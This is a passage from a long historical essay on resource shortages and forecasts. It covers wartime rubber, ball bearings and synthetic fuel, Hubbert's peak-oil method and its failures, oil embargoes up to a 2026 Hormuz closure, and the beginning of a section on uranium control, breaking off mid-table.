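Field thinks the rubber shortage also affected the fighting. The Allies originally planned to invade France in 1943 but did not do so until 1944. American rubber use was 222,000 tons higher in 1944 than in 1943, and Field treats the difference as roughly what an invasion required. Even emptying the stockpile in 1943 would have left the Allies about 83,000 tons short. This estimate is rough, since some of the increase may only reflect greater supply in 1944. The government's director of rubber programmes said in November 1945 that a lack of rubber equipment had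 not delayed any military operation. Field disputes this, pointing out that in 1944 the army was stripping tyres from vehicles at home to send to Europe. Landing craft were also scarce and the British were happy to wait, so rubber was probably one of several reasons why an invasion in 1943 would have been very difficult.

### What still needed natural rubber

Synthetic rubber did not end the shortage, because GR-S was a poor substitute in some of the uses that mattered most. It heats up more than natural rubber when it flexes, which is dangerous in a heavy tyre at speed. Passenger car tyres could be all synthetic, but most other products needed a blend of synthetic and natural rubber, and some, such as aircraft tyres, needed natural rubber alone. Making goods from blends also took up to a third more labour.

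Technical advisers told the Baruch committee in 1942 that only about 10 percent of the rubber in finished products would need to be natural. By the end of the war the actual share was about 30 percent. As a result, the synthetic rubber GR-S piled up unused in 1944 while stocks of natural rubber fell to 94,000 tons. The United States would have run out of natural rubber that year if the Allies had not diverted some from Ceylon, and officials expected it to run out in 1946 if the country had to invade Japan.

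Aircraft and heavy truck tyres still require natural rubber. In 2024 the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the American government, advised the government to consider a national stockpile. MITRE was concerned that China could cut off the supply from South-East Asia.

### The ball-bearing raids

Germany could make its own ball bearings, which are not scarce in the way that rubber is. But in 1943 about half of its bearings came from factories around one town, Schweinfurt, and American bombers set out to create a shortage by destroying those factories. The planners assumed that Germany could not fight without bearings, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which drew on captured records and interviews with German officials, agreed. But the raids had little effect on what Germany could produce.

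On 17 August 1943 about 200 bombers attacked Schweinfurt and 36 did not return. The city's output in September was 35 percent of its level before the raid. On 14 October 228 bombers attacked again, and the Germans shot down 62 and damaged 138 more. The Americans could not sustain such losses and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

The Germans used the time to put one man in charge of the industry, give him first claim on workers and materials, and disperse production. The bombs had damaged the buildings much more than the machines inside. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearings, and factories drew on large stocks of bearings. By the autumn of 1944 output was back to its old level despite further raids, and the survey found no evidence that the campaign had any measurable effect on essential war production.

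That finding applies only to the raids as the Americans carried them out, with a long pause after the second. From May 1944, by contrast, the Allies bombed Germany's synthetic oil plants again each time workers repaired them. This starved German forces of fuel. It also cut monthly nitrogen output from about 75,000 tons in early 1944 to about 20,000 by the end of the year, because the oil plants were by far the largest producers of synthetic nitrogen, and two plants made 60 percent of the German total. The government protected the supply for explosives by taking nitrogen from farms until there was almost none left to take, and munitions makers then had to pad out shells with rock salt. Synthetic nitrogen had saved Germany from a naval blockade thirty years earlier, but by 1944 most of it came from a few large factories within range of enemy bombers.

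Synthetic rubber had the same weakness, because the plants that made it depended on gas and hydrogen from the oil plants. By the end of 1944 output had fallen to 2,000 tons a month, about a sixth of its wartime peak. The survey judged that the shortage would have become critical if the war had continued, but found no sign that it had limited the German army before the war ended.

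## Did the oil run out when forecast?

Germany made oil from coal because it had few wells. The United States pumped more oil than any other country for most of the first half of the twentieth century, but its government geologists kept warning that the wells would soon run dry. Later forecasters extended the warning to the whole world.

### The first official warnings

In 1909 David Day of the US Geological Survey estimated that American fields would yield 10 to 24.5 billion barrels in total. If output kept growing, the smaller amount would be gone by about 1935. Ten years later David White, the Survey's chief geologist, thought that output might peak within three years and that about 7 billion barrels of recoverable oil were left.

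Other warnings survive mainly in later lists of failed predictions, so their exact wording is uncertain. According to those lists, the Bureau of Mines said in 1914 that only 5.7 billion barrels remained, and the Interior Department said in both 1939 and 1951 that American oil would last another 13 years.

None of this happened. According to Hubbert's *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), Americans had pumped 52.5 billion barrels by the end of 1955, more than twice Day's higher figure. Output was still rising.

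The 13-year figure probably came from dividing proved reserves by yearly output. American companies had 30 billion barrels of proved reserves at the start of 1956 and had pumped 2.42 billion the year before, so the reserves equaled 12.4 years of output. If the Interior Department calculated its figure this way, it was measuring the companies' working inventory, which had stayed at roughly the same number of years of output since 1939.

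### Hubbert's method

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, tried to improve on that division. In March 1956 he told a meeting of oil producers in San Antonio that American oil output would peak around 1965, or around 1970 if there was much more oil than he thought.

Hubbert reasoned that the output of any finite resource starts at zero and must end at zero. If you plot yearly output against time, the area under the curve is everything ever produced, so it can't exceed the recoverable total. Hubbert put that total at 150 billion barrels, with 130 billion on land and 20 billion offshore. The land figure was another geologist's estimate, which he raised to allow for better recovery. Each rectangle on his graph stood for 25 billion barrels, so the curve could cover only six, and past output had already filled two. Because output was still rising and old fields decline slowly, Hubbert found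 it "almost impossible" to draw a curve that peaked at any date much different from 1965.

He drew these curves by hand, as Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, points out. Only later did he base the method on the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that biologists and demographers use for growth towards a limit. If T is the recoverable total, Q is the oil produced so far and k is a growth constant, then:

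yearly output = k × Q × (1 − Q/T)

Early on, Q is small, the bracket is close to 1, and output grows by nearly k a year. As Q approaches T the bracket shrinks towards zero, and so does output. The right-hand side is largest when Q is half of T, so output peaks when half the recoverable oil has gone:

peak output = k × T/2 × 1/2 = k × T / 4

The 1955 figures are enough to find k. That year's output was 4.6 percent of all the oil produced by then. If the total was 150 billion barrels, 65 percent of it was left, so k was 4.6 / 0.65, or 7.1 percent. Peak output would then be 0.071 × 150 / 4, or about 2.7 billion barrels a year. The time to the peak is ln((T − Q)/Q) / k, where T is the total and Q is the oil already produced, or 8.7 years from the start of 1956. The table gives the same calculation for Hubbert's second case and for two larger totals that government experts proposed.

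| Recoverable US total, billion barrels | Who proposed it | Growth constant | Peak year | Peak output, billion barrels a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Hubbert, as most likely | 7.1% | 1964 | 2.7 |
| 200 | Hubbert, as a high case | 6.3% | 1972 | 3.1 |
| 300 | Interior Department, 1956 | 5.6% | 1983 | 4.2 |
| 590 | Geological Survey, early 1960s | 5.1% | 2002 | 7.5 |

The formula comes close to the dates Hubbert read off his hand-drawn curves. An archived version of Wikipedia's *Hubbert peak theory* gives a growth constant of 6 percent for both his cases, but that can't be right for the smaller one. With 200 billion barrels, 6 percent works and puts the peak at 3.0 billion barrels a year. With 150 billion, it puts the peak at 2.25 billion, which is less than Americans pumped in 1955.

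### The peak of 1970

American oil output peaked in November 1970 at 10 million barrels a day, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. Hubbert had correctly predicted the year fourteen years earlier, while the Geological Survey's experts were much less accurate. In 1962 Vincent McKelvey, later the Survey's director, called 590 billion barrels a conservative estimate of the country's total recoverable oil, according to Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament*. Under the logistic formula, that total would have put the peak after 2000.

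Hubbert had also said that the gap between the oil the United States wanted and the oil it could produce would widen. American oil imports roughly doubled between 1970 and 1973, from 3.2 million to 6.2 million barrels a day.

Hubbert was somewhat lucky, though. His correct forecast of a 1970 peak in US output came from his high case, for which he had arbitrarily added 50 billion barrels to his estimate of recoverable oil, according to AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert’s Curve Piqued Interest*. Output in 1970 was 3.5 billion barrels, compared with 3 billion in that case.

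Hubbert's estimate of total US oil production was also too low. By 2021 Americans had pumped 239 billion barrels, and at recent rates they will pass 300 billion in the mid-2030s. If Hubbert had put 300 billion into the formula, he would have forecast a peak in 1983. He got the date right partly because his low estimate offset the error of assuming a single symmetrical curve.

American oil output fell for 38 years after 1970, to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008, and this made Hubbert famous. But production can follow a bell curve for reasons other than depletion. Deming cites Pennsylvania's anthracite, a hard coal. Its output rose and fell almost symmetrically, but it fell because customers stopped wanting the coal, and plenty was left in the ground. American oil did not follow Hubbert's downward slope closely. By 2000, well before the shale boom, output was 2.3 times what his curve implied, writes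 the energy scholar Vaclav Smil in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalyptic Thinking*.

### From Carter to the Pentagon

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States and cut their output, and the price of oil quadrupled. Many Americans took the shortage as proof that Hubbert had been right about geology. A few economists, such as M. A. Adelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the shortage had a political cause and would pass. Lynch (2019) writes in *The Origins of Resource Pessimism and its Consequences* that people derided these economists as naive.

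President Jimmy Carter told Americans in April 1977 that oil and gas were "simply running out" and that world oil output could probably rise for only another six or eight years. That spring the CIA forecast that Soviet output would soon peak too. McKelvey, who still thought oil was plentiful, resigned as head of the Geological Survey under pressure from the administration, which delighted Hubbert.

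For a few years Carter seemed to be right. World output did fall in the early 1980s, but mostly because prices had jumped again after the Iranian revolution and consumers had cut back. Output then recovered. The world pumped 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 and 34 billion in 2018.

The next wave of forecasts began in March 1998, when oil was very cheap. Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, two veterans of the oil industry, published "The End of Cheap Oil" in Scientific American. They fitted a bell curve to world oil output and forecast that it would peak soon after 2000 and then decline for good. Hubbert had used the same method in 1956 and expected a world peak in about 2000. Kenneth Deffeyes, another geologist, later predicted that the peak would come on Thanksgiving Day, 24 November 2005. World crude output was nearly 14 percent higher in 2018 than in 2005.

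Some followers expected much worse than expensive petrol. The geologist L. F. Ivanhoe wrote of "the inevitable doomsday", and the engineer Richard Duncan thought people would return to living as hunter-gatherers. The curve describes only oil output and does not predict any of these consequences.

Hirsch, Bezdek and Wendling (2005) were more careful. In *Peaking of World Oil Production*, a report for the US Department of Energy, they surveyed other people's forecasts of the peak, which ranged from 2005 to 2037 (CounterPunch, 2005), but did not forecast a date of their own. They argued that whenever the peak came, the world would need more than a decade of preparation to avoid severe shortages. If governments waited for the peak before starting crash programmes, they wrote, liquid fuel would run short for two decades or more.

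The peak has not come, so that forecast is untested, but American shale offers a rough check on the time scale. US output took ten years to rise from 1.8 billion barrels in 2008 to 4 billion in 2018, without a government crash programme. Hirsch and colleagues were probably about right on how long a large new supply takes, but too doubtful that anyone would build it without such a programme.

In 2010 the US Joint Forces Command, which then handled the military's joint training and planning, warned that the world's spare oil production capacity could disappear by 2012, and that output could fall short of demand by nearly 10 million barrels a day as early as 2015. By 2015 there was a glut, and the price of oil had more than halved since mid-2014.

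### Shale

Shale and similar rocks hold a great deal of oil, but it can't flow through them to an ordinary well. Drillers now turn the well sideways to run through the oil-bearing layer for a mile or more. They then pump in water and sand at high pressure. The water cracks the rock, and the sand keeps the cracks open so oil can seep out. Fracturing rock this way was about 60 years old when the boom began, but companies had not combined it with horizontal drilling on this scale.

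U.S. oil output rose from 2009 and passed its 1970 record in 2018. In 2019 Americans pumped 4.5 billion barrels, which Deming calculates was more than 13 times the amount on Hubbert's most likely curve and more than six times the amount on his high one. By 2021 they had pumped 239 billion barrels in total, 39 billion more than his high case allowed for all time. The comparison is perhaps partly unfair to Hubbert, because the total includes roughly 18 billion barrels from Alaska, which was not yet a state in 1956 and which he seems to have left out. Without Alaska, the total still exceeds his high case of 200 billion.

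Hubbert had seen something like this happen before. His 1956 paper includes the history of oil in two states. In Ohio, output peaked in about 1896 and then slowly declined. In Illinois, it rose after 1905, when drillers found oil from rocks visible at the surface, and declined for 25 years. Then in 1937 geologists began using seismographs to find oil hidden under glacial debris, and by 1940 output had reached a new peak about four times as high as the first. Hubbert even wrote that output passes through "one or several maxima". But he drew the national curve like Ohio's, with one peak, and expected better techniques only to slow the decline. (Ohio has since had a second boom as well, and in 2019 it produced more oil than in the 1890s.)

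Deming blames Hubbert's politics for the error in his forecast. In the 1930s, Hubbert wrote the study manual for technocracy, a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy without prices. A bad motive doesn't make a forecast wrong, but the link is plausible because his method doesn't account for price. When oil gets more expensive, companies drill rock they used to ignore, but his forecast curve doesn't change.

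### Why the total kept growing

Hubbert's estimate of 150 billion barrels covered only the oil under the United States that companies could extract with the methods of 1956, which left about two-thirds of it in the ground. Better methods would add to the total even if no one found a new field. Lynch, an economist who has argued against peak oil since the 1990s, reports that the average share recovered from a field has risen from 10 percent in the early twentieth century to 35 percent.

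Companies also learned to extract oil from new places. In 1965 they could not develop fields under more than about 100 metres of water, so no one counted that oil as recoverable. The largest revisions were for shale. According to Lynch, the official estimate for the Permian basin of Texas and New Mexico rose from 2 billion barrels in 2011 to 66 billion by 2019.

Price matters as much as technique. *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026), from the US government's energy statistics agency, the EIA, reports that oil executives surveyed in March 2026 said they needed $63 to $69 a barrel to cover their costs in the Permian's two largest basins. In the late 1990s oil sold for about $11. Even allowing for inflation, a company that knew exactly how to extract the shale oil would have left it in the ground, and a geologist who counted only profitable oil would have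 been right to exclude it.

Forecasters who treated the total amount of recoverable oil as fixed had to keep raising their estimates of it. Hubbert's estimate for the world rose from 1,250 billion barrels in 1956 to 2,000 billion in 1973. Campbell's rose from 1,575 billion in 1989 to 1,950 billion in 2002. The Geological Survey's doubled between 1982 and 2010, from about 1,800 billion to 3,600 billion. Each increase also moves the forecast peak later.

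The geologist A. I. Levorsen told Hubbert at a United Nations conference in 1949 that an undiscovered oil pool exists only as an idea in the mind of a geologist. Hubbert called this metaphysical and replied that the amount of oil doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about it. He was right about the oil in the rock, which is finite. But the date of the peak depends on how much of that oil people will learn to extract and what they will pay for it, which nobody could have measured in 1949.

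### What the peak-oil authors got right

Ugo Bardi, an Italian chemist and a leading peak-oil author, accepts in *Peak Oil, 20 Years Later* (2018) that forecasters missed the date of the world peak and misjudged unconventional oil from sources such as shale and tar sands. He still thinks the theory was a valuable warning, and that economists dismissed it because it clashed with their belief in endless growth.

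Production of conventional oil, which flows from ordinary wells, did stop growing. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing countries, said in its 2010 *World Energy Outlook* that conventional crude had probably peaked in 2006. Most of the growth in world oil output since then has come from other sources. If you read Campbell and Laherrère as forecasting only conventional oil, they were off by a few years.

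The official agencies also erred, but by overestimating supply. Kurt Cobb, a writer sympathetic to peak oil, reviewed their forecasts in *Previous long-term government, industry oil forecasts badly overestimated supply* (Resilience, 2012). In 2000 the EIA forecast world production of 93.2 million barrels a day of oil and other liquid fuels in 2010. The IEA forecast 95.8 million, and the US National Intelligence Council implied about 92 million. Actual production was 87.1 million. The EIA and the IEA expected a price of about $28 a barrel, but the average was nearly $80.

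The recession that began in 2008 must account for part of the gap, because it reduced demand for oil. But weak demand alone would have made oil cheap, and it was expensive. Supply was tighter than the agencies had expected, partly because they had underestimated how fast China and India would grow. Someone who believed the title "The End of Cheap Oil" in 1998 would have been better prepared for the next fifteen years than someone who trusted the agencies.

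High oil prices did not last, which counts against the peak-oil authors. Those prices financed the shale boom, which then brought them down. In 2012 Cobb was sceptical of fracturing and advised caution when the agencies said it would make oil plentiful. American oil output has since roughly doubled. The agencies had been too optimistic in 2000, but by 2012 they were closer to the truth than Cobb was.

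Cobb also argues that governments should plan for the pessimistic case even if the peak-oil forecasts were inaccurate. If a forecast of supply is too low, he says, people get more oil than they expected and nobody suffers much, but if it is too high, the shortage can do serious damage. This seems right, but it assumes that preparing for scarcity has almost no downside. In the 1970s, for example, American policy favoured coal because officials thought natural gas was scarce, and Lynch points out that this made global warming worse. Some believers' own preparations were also useless to anyone else. Bardi describes members of the peak-oil movement stocking up on food, guns and ammunition rather than proposing policies.

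### Output up to 2026

The United States produced a record 13.7 million barrels of crude a day in 2025, about 40 percent more than in 1970. In September 2026 it produced 13.99 million, according to Oil Market Daily's *At 13.99 Million Barrels a Day, U.S. Crude Output Edged Up* (2026). EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), published in October, forecasts an average of 14.3 million in 2027. The Permian alone produces about 6.8 million barrels a day, slightly more than the whole country did in the year before Hubbert's lecture.

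World supply of oil and other liquids was about 106.2 million barrels a day in 2025, according to an IEA estimate reported that December by Noor Trends, a trading website. The IEA expects supply to fall by 4.3 million barrels a day in 2026, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *IEA* report, mainly because war has largely closed the Strait of Hormuz. Depletion explains little of the fall, since Gulf producers shut down working wells when they could no longer ship the oil, and by September they had restarted more than half of the output they had stopped in May.

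## Have oil cut-offs decided wars and rivalries?

Even when the world has plenty of oil, an enemy can stop a particular country from getting it. Britain ran little risk of this while its warships burned British coal, but it gave up that protection by turning to oil shortly before the First World War.

### The Royal Navy's change to oil

In 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, ordered five fast battleships that burned only oil. Oil holds more energy than the same weight of coal, so the ships could steam faster and farther. They could also refuel at sea and needed far fewer stokers. But Britain had almost no oil, so Churchill planned to buy it from many places. "Safety and certainty in oil lie in variety and variety alone," he told Parliament in 1913. The next year the government paid about £2.2 million for a controlling share of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP.

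In 1917 German submarines sank so many tankers that the British navy's oil reserve fell to about three months' supply. Convoys and American tankers ended the crisis, and over the whole war the United States supplied about 80 percent of the Allies' oil. Lord Curzon, who had sat in the war cabinet, exaggerated when he said afterwards that the Allies had "floated to victory upon a wave of oil", because armies still moved mostly by rail and on horses. But Jevons had thought that a leading industrial country could not run on imported fuel, and the navy did so through a world war because the main producer was friendly and the Allies could protect the sea route.

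### The embargo on Japan

In 1941 Japan bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States. It had been at war in China for four years, and in July its troops moved into southern Indochina, which brought them closer to the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Roosevelt froze Japan's American assets on 26 July. He may have meant to keep selling Japan some oil, but the officials who controlled the frozen money never released any to pay for it. Britain and the Dutch cut off trade too.

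American officials disagreed about what Japan would do. Stanley Hornbeck, the State Department's senior adviser on Asia, expected it to back down. On 27 November he offered odds of five to one that the United States and Japan would not be at war by 15 December. Roosevelt had been closer to the truth in July, when he said he had not stopped the oil a year earlier because Japan would have gone for the East Indies, "and you would have had war".

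The head of Japan's naval staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor on 31 July that the country's oil would last two years, or a year and a half if war came. Every month of talks therefore left Japan weaker. The United States would renew trade only if Japan withdrew from China, which the Japanese army refused to do. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December and had captured the East Indies by March.

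The embargo explains the timing of the attack better than it explains Japan's ambitions. Japanese leaders had already decided on 2 July to push south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. But they would have had much less reason to fight that winter if oil shipments had continued.

Capturing the wells did not end Japan's oil shortage, because American submarines sank the tankers that carried the oil home. Imports fell from about 37 million barrels in 1940 to 14.5 million in 1943 and 5 million in 1944, and almost nothing arrived in 1945. The navy cut pilot training and kept much of its fleet near Singapore, close to the fuel. The forecast that Japan could not fight a long war without foreign oil was right, but the forecast that mattered in 1941, that Japan would give way to the cut-off, was wrong.

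### The raids on German synthetic fuel

German forces also ran short of fuel in the end, mainly because of the repeated raids on the plants that made oil from coal. Those plants produced over 90 percent of Germany's aviation petrol. The American bombing survey recorded how quickly output fell after the main attacks began on 12 May 1944:

| Month in 1944 | All synthetic fuel, tons | Aviation petrol from synthetic plants, tons |
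|---|---|---|
| April | 316,000 (monthly average before the raids) | 175,000 |
| June | 107,000 | not given |
| July | not given | 30,000 |
| September | 17,000 | 5,000 |

Output recovered a little that winter but stayed far below its old level. The air force had too little fuel to fly all its fighters or train all its recruits. The survey also describes 1,200 German tanks massed against the Soviet army in early 1945 that could not move for lack of petrol.

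The Allied bombing of Germany's synthetic fuel plants in 1944 is the clearest case of an oil cut-off crippling a country at war. It did not decide the war by itself, since Germany was already retreating in the east and the Allies landed in Normandy less than four weeks after the first big raid. Soviet troops also took the Romanian oilfields in August. The fuel shortage probably shortened the war, perhaps by months.

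### The 1973 embargo

In October 1973, while Egypt and Syria were fighting Israel, the Arab oil producers cut output to try to change other countries' policies, and promised to keep cutting until Israel left the land it had occupied in 1967. They also banned sales to the United States, which was flying weapons to Israel, and to the Netherlands. By December they had taken about 5 million barrels a day off the market, roughly 9 percent of world output.

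The ban on particular countries hardly worked. Oil companies sent Arab oil to permitted customers and other oil to the United States and the Netherlands, so all of them lost a broadly similar share of their supply. The Dutch government temporarily banned Sunday driving and hinted to its neighbours that they depended on Dutch gas. In the United States, price controls and government allocation made the shortage worse by sending petrol to the wrong places, and drivers queued for hours.

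Everyone paid the higher price, though, and the output cuts did change what some governments said. In November the European Community called on Israel to end its occupation, and Japan did the same and threatened to reconsider its relations with Israel. The producers rewarded both with milder treatment. The United States kept arming Israel. Its secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, negotiated a limited Israeli withdrawal from the Suez Canal in January 1974. The producers lifted the ban on oil sales to the United States in March, although Israel still held nearly all the occupied land.

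The embargo had a much larger effect on energy policy. The importing countries founded the IEA in 1974 to coordinate emergency stocks, and the following year Congress created a national oil reserve and fuel-economy standards for cars. These measures were still in place when the Strait of Hormuz closed 52 years later.

### The CIA's forecast of a Soviet shortage

In 1977 the CIA forecast that the Soviet Union, the world's largest oil producer, would soon be short of oil. In a secret memo that March, quoted in *Soviet Oil Production* on the military-affairs website GlobalSecurity.org, the agency predicted that output would peak at 11 to 12 million barrels a day by the early 1980s at the latest and then fall sharply. Soviet companies had found no large new fields near the old ones, and they were pumping so much water into the old fields to push out the oil that they needed powerful pumps, which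 only American firms made.

In April the CIA published *The International Energy Situation*, which forecast that the Soviet Union would become a substantial oil importer and that world demand would exceed capacity by 1985. It estimated that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe together would need to import 3.5 to 4.5 million barrels a day.

| Million barrels a day in 1985 | CIA forecast, 1977 | What happened |
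|---|---|---|
| Soviet output | 8 to 10 | about 11.9 |
| Soviet consumption | 9.4 to 10.1 | 8.9 |
| Soviet bloc's oil trade | imports of 3.5 to 4.5 | still a net exporter |

Soviet oil output peaked in 1987 at 12.48 million barrels a day, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Soviet Oil Industry Woes May Extend Crisis*, and was about the same in 1988. There was a world oil glut in 1985, and the price collapsed in 1986.

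The CIA was right about the flooded wells, but it underestimated Soviet reserves and did not expect Moscow to move so much money into Siberian oil in the middle of a five-year plan. *Soviet Oil Production* suggests, without offering evidence, that Soviet leaders may have done this partly because they read the CIA's report, in which case the forecast helped prevent what it predicted. But Soviet planners would have known about the problems in their own wells without the CIA.

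The CIA's forecast that the Soviet bloc would become a net oil importer was weak from the start. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Soviet Oil Situation* (1978) records that Senate staff consulted some two dozen oil experts, nearly all of whom thought the Soviet Union would avoid becoming a net importer. The CIA's own analysts agreed. They had calculated how much oil the bloc would need if it kept growing and saved no fuel, and one admitted to an "unwarranted assumption" that it would import any shortfall. Moscow could not have afforded the imports, because oil sales earned about 40 percent of its hard currency. But the agency's director gave Congress the import figure without these caveats.

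President Carter used the CIA's work to win support for his energy plan, but its influence on American policy in the Gulf is harder to establish. In January 1980, a month after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, Carter declared that the United States would use force if necessary to keep outsiders from controlling the Gulf. *Soviet Oil Production* claims that the CIA's forecasts provided the basis for the Rapid Deployment Force, the military command set up that year for such emergencies. A Soviet Union desperate for oil would certainly have made the invasion look more alarming. But the Iranian revolution and hostage crisis were reason enough to create the force, so the forecasts probably strengthened a case others had already made.

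In January 1981 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet oil output in 1985 to between 10 and 11 million barrels a day, which was still too low, and moved its forecast of a serious shortfall back to 1990. That May the press article *Crisis Postponed?* (1981) reported that the agency no longer expected Russia to become a big importer soon. Oil & Gas Journal's *Production Rise, Consumption Fall May Turn Soviet Oil Exports Higher* shows that the Soviet Union was still exporting 2.3 million barrels a day in 1990. The country broke up the following year, although it had been the world's largest oil producer for most of its last two decades. This is evidence against forecasts that the country with the most oil will be the strongest.

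### The closing of the Strait of Hormuz

Before the war that began on 28 February 2026, tankers carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. After the American and Israeli attack, Iran began attacking ships there, and the flow fell to 2.7 million barrels a day, according to OGN's *Strait of Hormuz crisis reshapes global oil markets* (2026).

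In April Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, told Fortune (2026) that the world was losing about 13 million barrels a day, compared with 5 million in each of the oil crises of the 1970s. The losses were closer as a share of world output, at about 12 percent against 9 percent in 1973, because the world now uses much more oil. Total lost output from the Gulf passed 1 billion barrels by May and reached 2.8 billion, or nearly four weeks of world supply, by the end of October, according to IEA figures reported in International Business Times' *Iran War Wipes Out 2.8 Billion Barrels Of Oil Supply* (2026).

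Benchmark crude reached a record $144 a barrel in early April, more than twice its pre-war price. In June the United States and Iran agreed to end the war and reopen the strait, but fighting resumed in July. Brent, the main international crude, was back above $100 by late July. It passed $100 again on 9 September (Munroe and Mukherjee, 2026, *Brent crude rises above $100 a barrel as Middle East conflict intensifies*). It rose sharply in October, then fell to $91.95 on 18 November.

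Forecasters struggled to predict the 2026 oil balance. In November 2025 the IEA expected a record surplus of just over 4 million barrels a day for 2026, according to Bloomberg's *IEA Boosts Forecast of Record Oil Glut for a Sixth Month* (2025). By May 2026 it was forecasting a shortfall of 1.78 million barrels a day for the year and expected traffic through the strait to resume gradually from the third quarter, as Zawya (2026) reported. Traffic did resume at about that time, although it needed American escorts.

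The agency's forecast for consumption was much less accurate. In May it forecast that second-quarter demand would be 2.45 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, according to WorldPorts' *Strait of Hormuz crisis triggering record contraction of global oil inventories* (2026). Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) reports that by November the agency estimated the fall at 5 million barrels a day.

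In late May, *The timing of the impending crude crisis* (Brooks and Harris, 2026) set out a timeline of rising oil prices as the world's reserves ran down. Prices climbed again in the summer and autumn, but at the start of December Brent was still about a third below its April record.

### Why the world economy kept growing

In late August, six months into the war, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Crude Calculations* concluded that the largest oil disruption in history had barely slowed global growth. In July, the International Monetary Fund had forecast 3 percent growth for 2026, only modestly lower than before, though it assumed no major escalation. Adjusted for inflation, oil prices were still well below their peaks in earlier crises.

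In the article, Vijay Vaitheeswaran lists several factors that softened the shock. The market had been heading for a glut. Rich countries released about 273 million barrels from emergency stocks. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent millions of barrels a day through pipelines that bypass the strait. Shale had turned the United States from an importer into an exporter.

Even after producers had used the pipelines, the loss averaged about 11.4 million barrels a day from March to October. If the IEA's pre-war forecast was right, the expected surplus would have covered about a third of it. Lower consumption covered roughly another third, and the emergency release about a tenth. Most of the rest presumably came from companies' own stocks and from producers elsewhere. Shale helped because the production already existed, as American output rose by only about 0.3 million barrels a day between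 2025 and September 2026.

Vaitheeswaran thinks the real surprise was demand, above all in China, which cut its seaborne crude imports by more than 5 million barrels a day through June, over 40 percent below pre-war levels. He takes this as proof that a government can reduce demand quickly and calmly. He may be partly right, but a country can also import less by drawing on its stored oil, which runs out. The world economy also uses less than half as much oil for each dollar of output as it did in 1973, so the same percentage loss now does less damage.

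### Who was hurt, and the position in December 2026

World growth figures barely reflect losses in poor countries, which make up a small part of the world economy. Vaitheeswaran reports that the poorest consumers in Africa and Asia suffered most. Fuel prices in Nigeria rose by nearly 50 percent, and the war widened Bangladesh's budget deficit. Falling demand cushions the world market, but for many of these people it meant going without fuel. Airlines and petrochemical makers also cut back sharply. Saudi Aramco, which could use the pipeline to the Red Sea, reported in August that its net profit had risen by 44 percent.

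By November, the IEA's yearly outlook was warning that consumers and high prices were increasingly absorbing the shock as other buffers ran down, according to Gulf Times' *Mideast crisis 'largest threat' to energy security ever* (2026). But the market was also recovering. In October, world supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began, and stocks rose by 52 million barrels. Diesel remained scarce, partly because attacks on Russian refineries and ports had reduced Russia's exports too.

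Associated Press' *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Gulf exported about 13 million barrels of crude a day in November, some 80 percent of the pre-war level. About two-thirds of it goes through the Strait of Hormuz and the rest by pipeline. The tankers using the strait sail at night under American protection, with their location signals off, and transfer their cargo to other ships outside. Twenty-six seafarers have died since the war began. According to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026), five tankers struck mines in the first two days of that week and Brent stood at $96.30, but traders still expect a glut in 2027.

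Iran has shown that it can close the Strait of Hormuz for months at a time, but after nine months this has not won it the war. Buyers have no quick substitute for at least part of the supply they have lost. Iran has been less successful at inflicting more pain than it suffers, because the American navy has blockaded it in turn.

The Gulf producers may also lose customers permanently because of the closure. The IEA has modelled a case in which governments respond by speeding up electrification and saving energy, and the world uses 97 million barrels of oil a day in 2035, compared with just over 101 million under current plans, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Middle East Conflict Could Cut Global Oil Demand by 4%* (2026). Aramco is studying new export routes and more overseas storage so that it can keep supplying its customers the next time the strait closes.

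## Did control of uranium decide who could build nuclear weapons?

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, even though the United States and Britain had set out to buy up the uranium supply during the Second World War. American officials had hoped that a country denied uranium could not find another supplier, as it usually can with oil. Atomic bombs need uranium, and geologists knew of only a few rich deposits.

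### The ore monopoly

Before the war, industry used uranium for little except yellow pigment, miners dug up the ore mostly for its radium, and few people had looked for new deposits. In April 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, told the secretary of war that the only fairly large known sources were in the Belgian Congo, northern Canada and the Colorado Plateau (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945). The Congo's ore was by far the richest of the three.

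Bomb makers need a lot of ore because only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment plants separate it from the rest, which is nearly all uranium-238. Bomb makers can instead use a reactor to turn some of the uranium-238 in natural uranium into plutonium, then extract the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. Medvedev reports in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, asked for 200 tonnes of pure uranium metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for one that would make plutonium.

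In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill created the Combined Development Trust to buy ore abroad, both to save North American ore and to keep foreign ore from rivals. The United States and Britain each put in $12.5 million, and Groves chaired it. That September Belgium agreed to sell a large amount of Congolese ore and to give the two governments conditional control over the rest for another ten years.

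Groves reported on its position in December 1945, in a letter that the State Department later published as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* (1945). The share that the Trust's group of countries controlled depended on which deposits he counted:

| Uranium counted | Share controlled by the Trust's group | Who had the rest |
|---|---|---|
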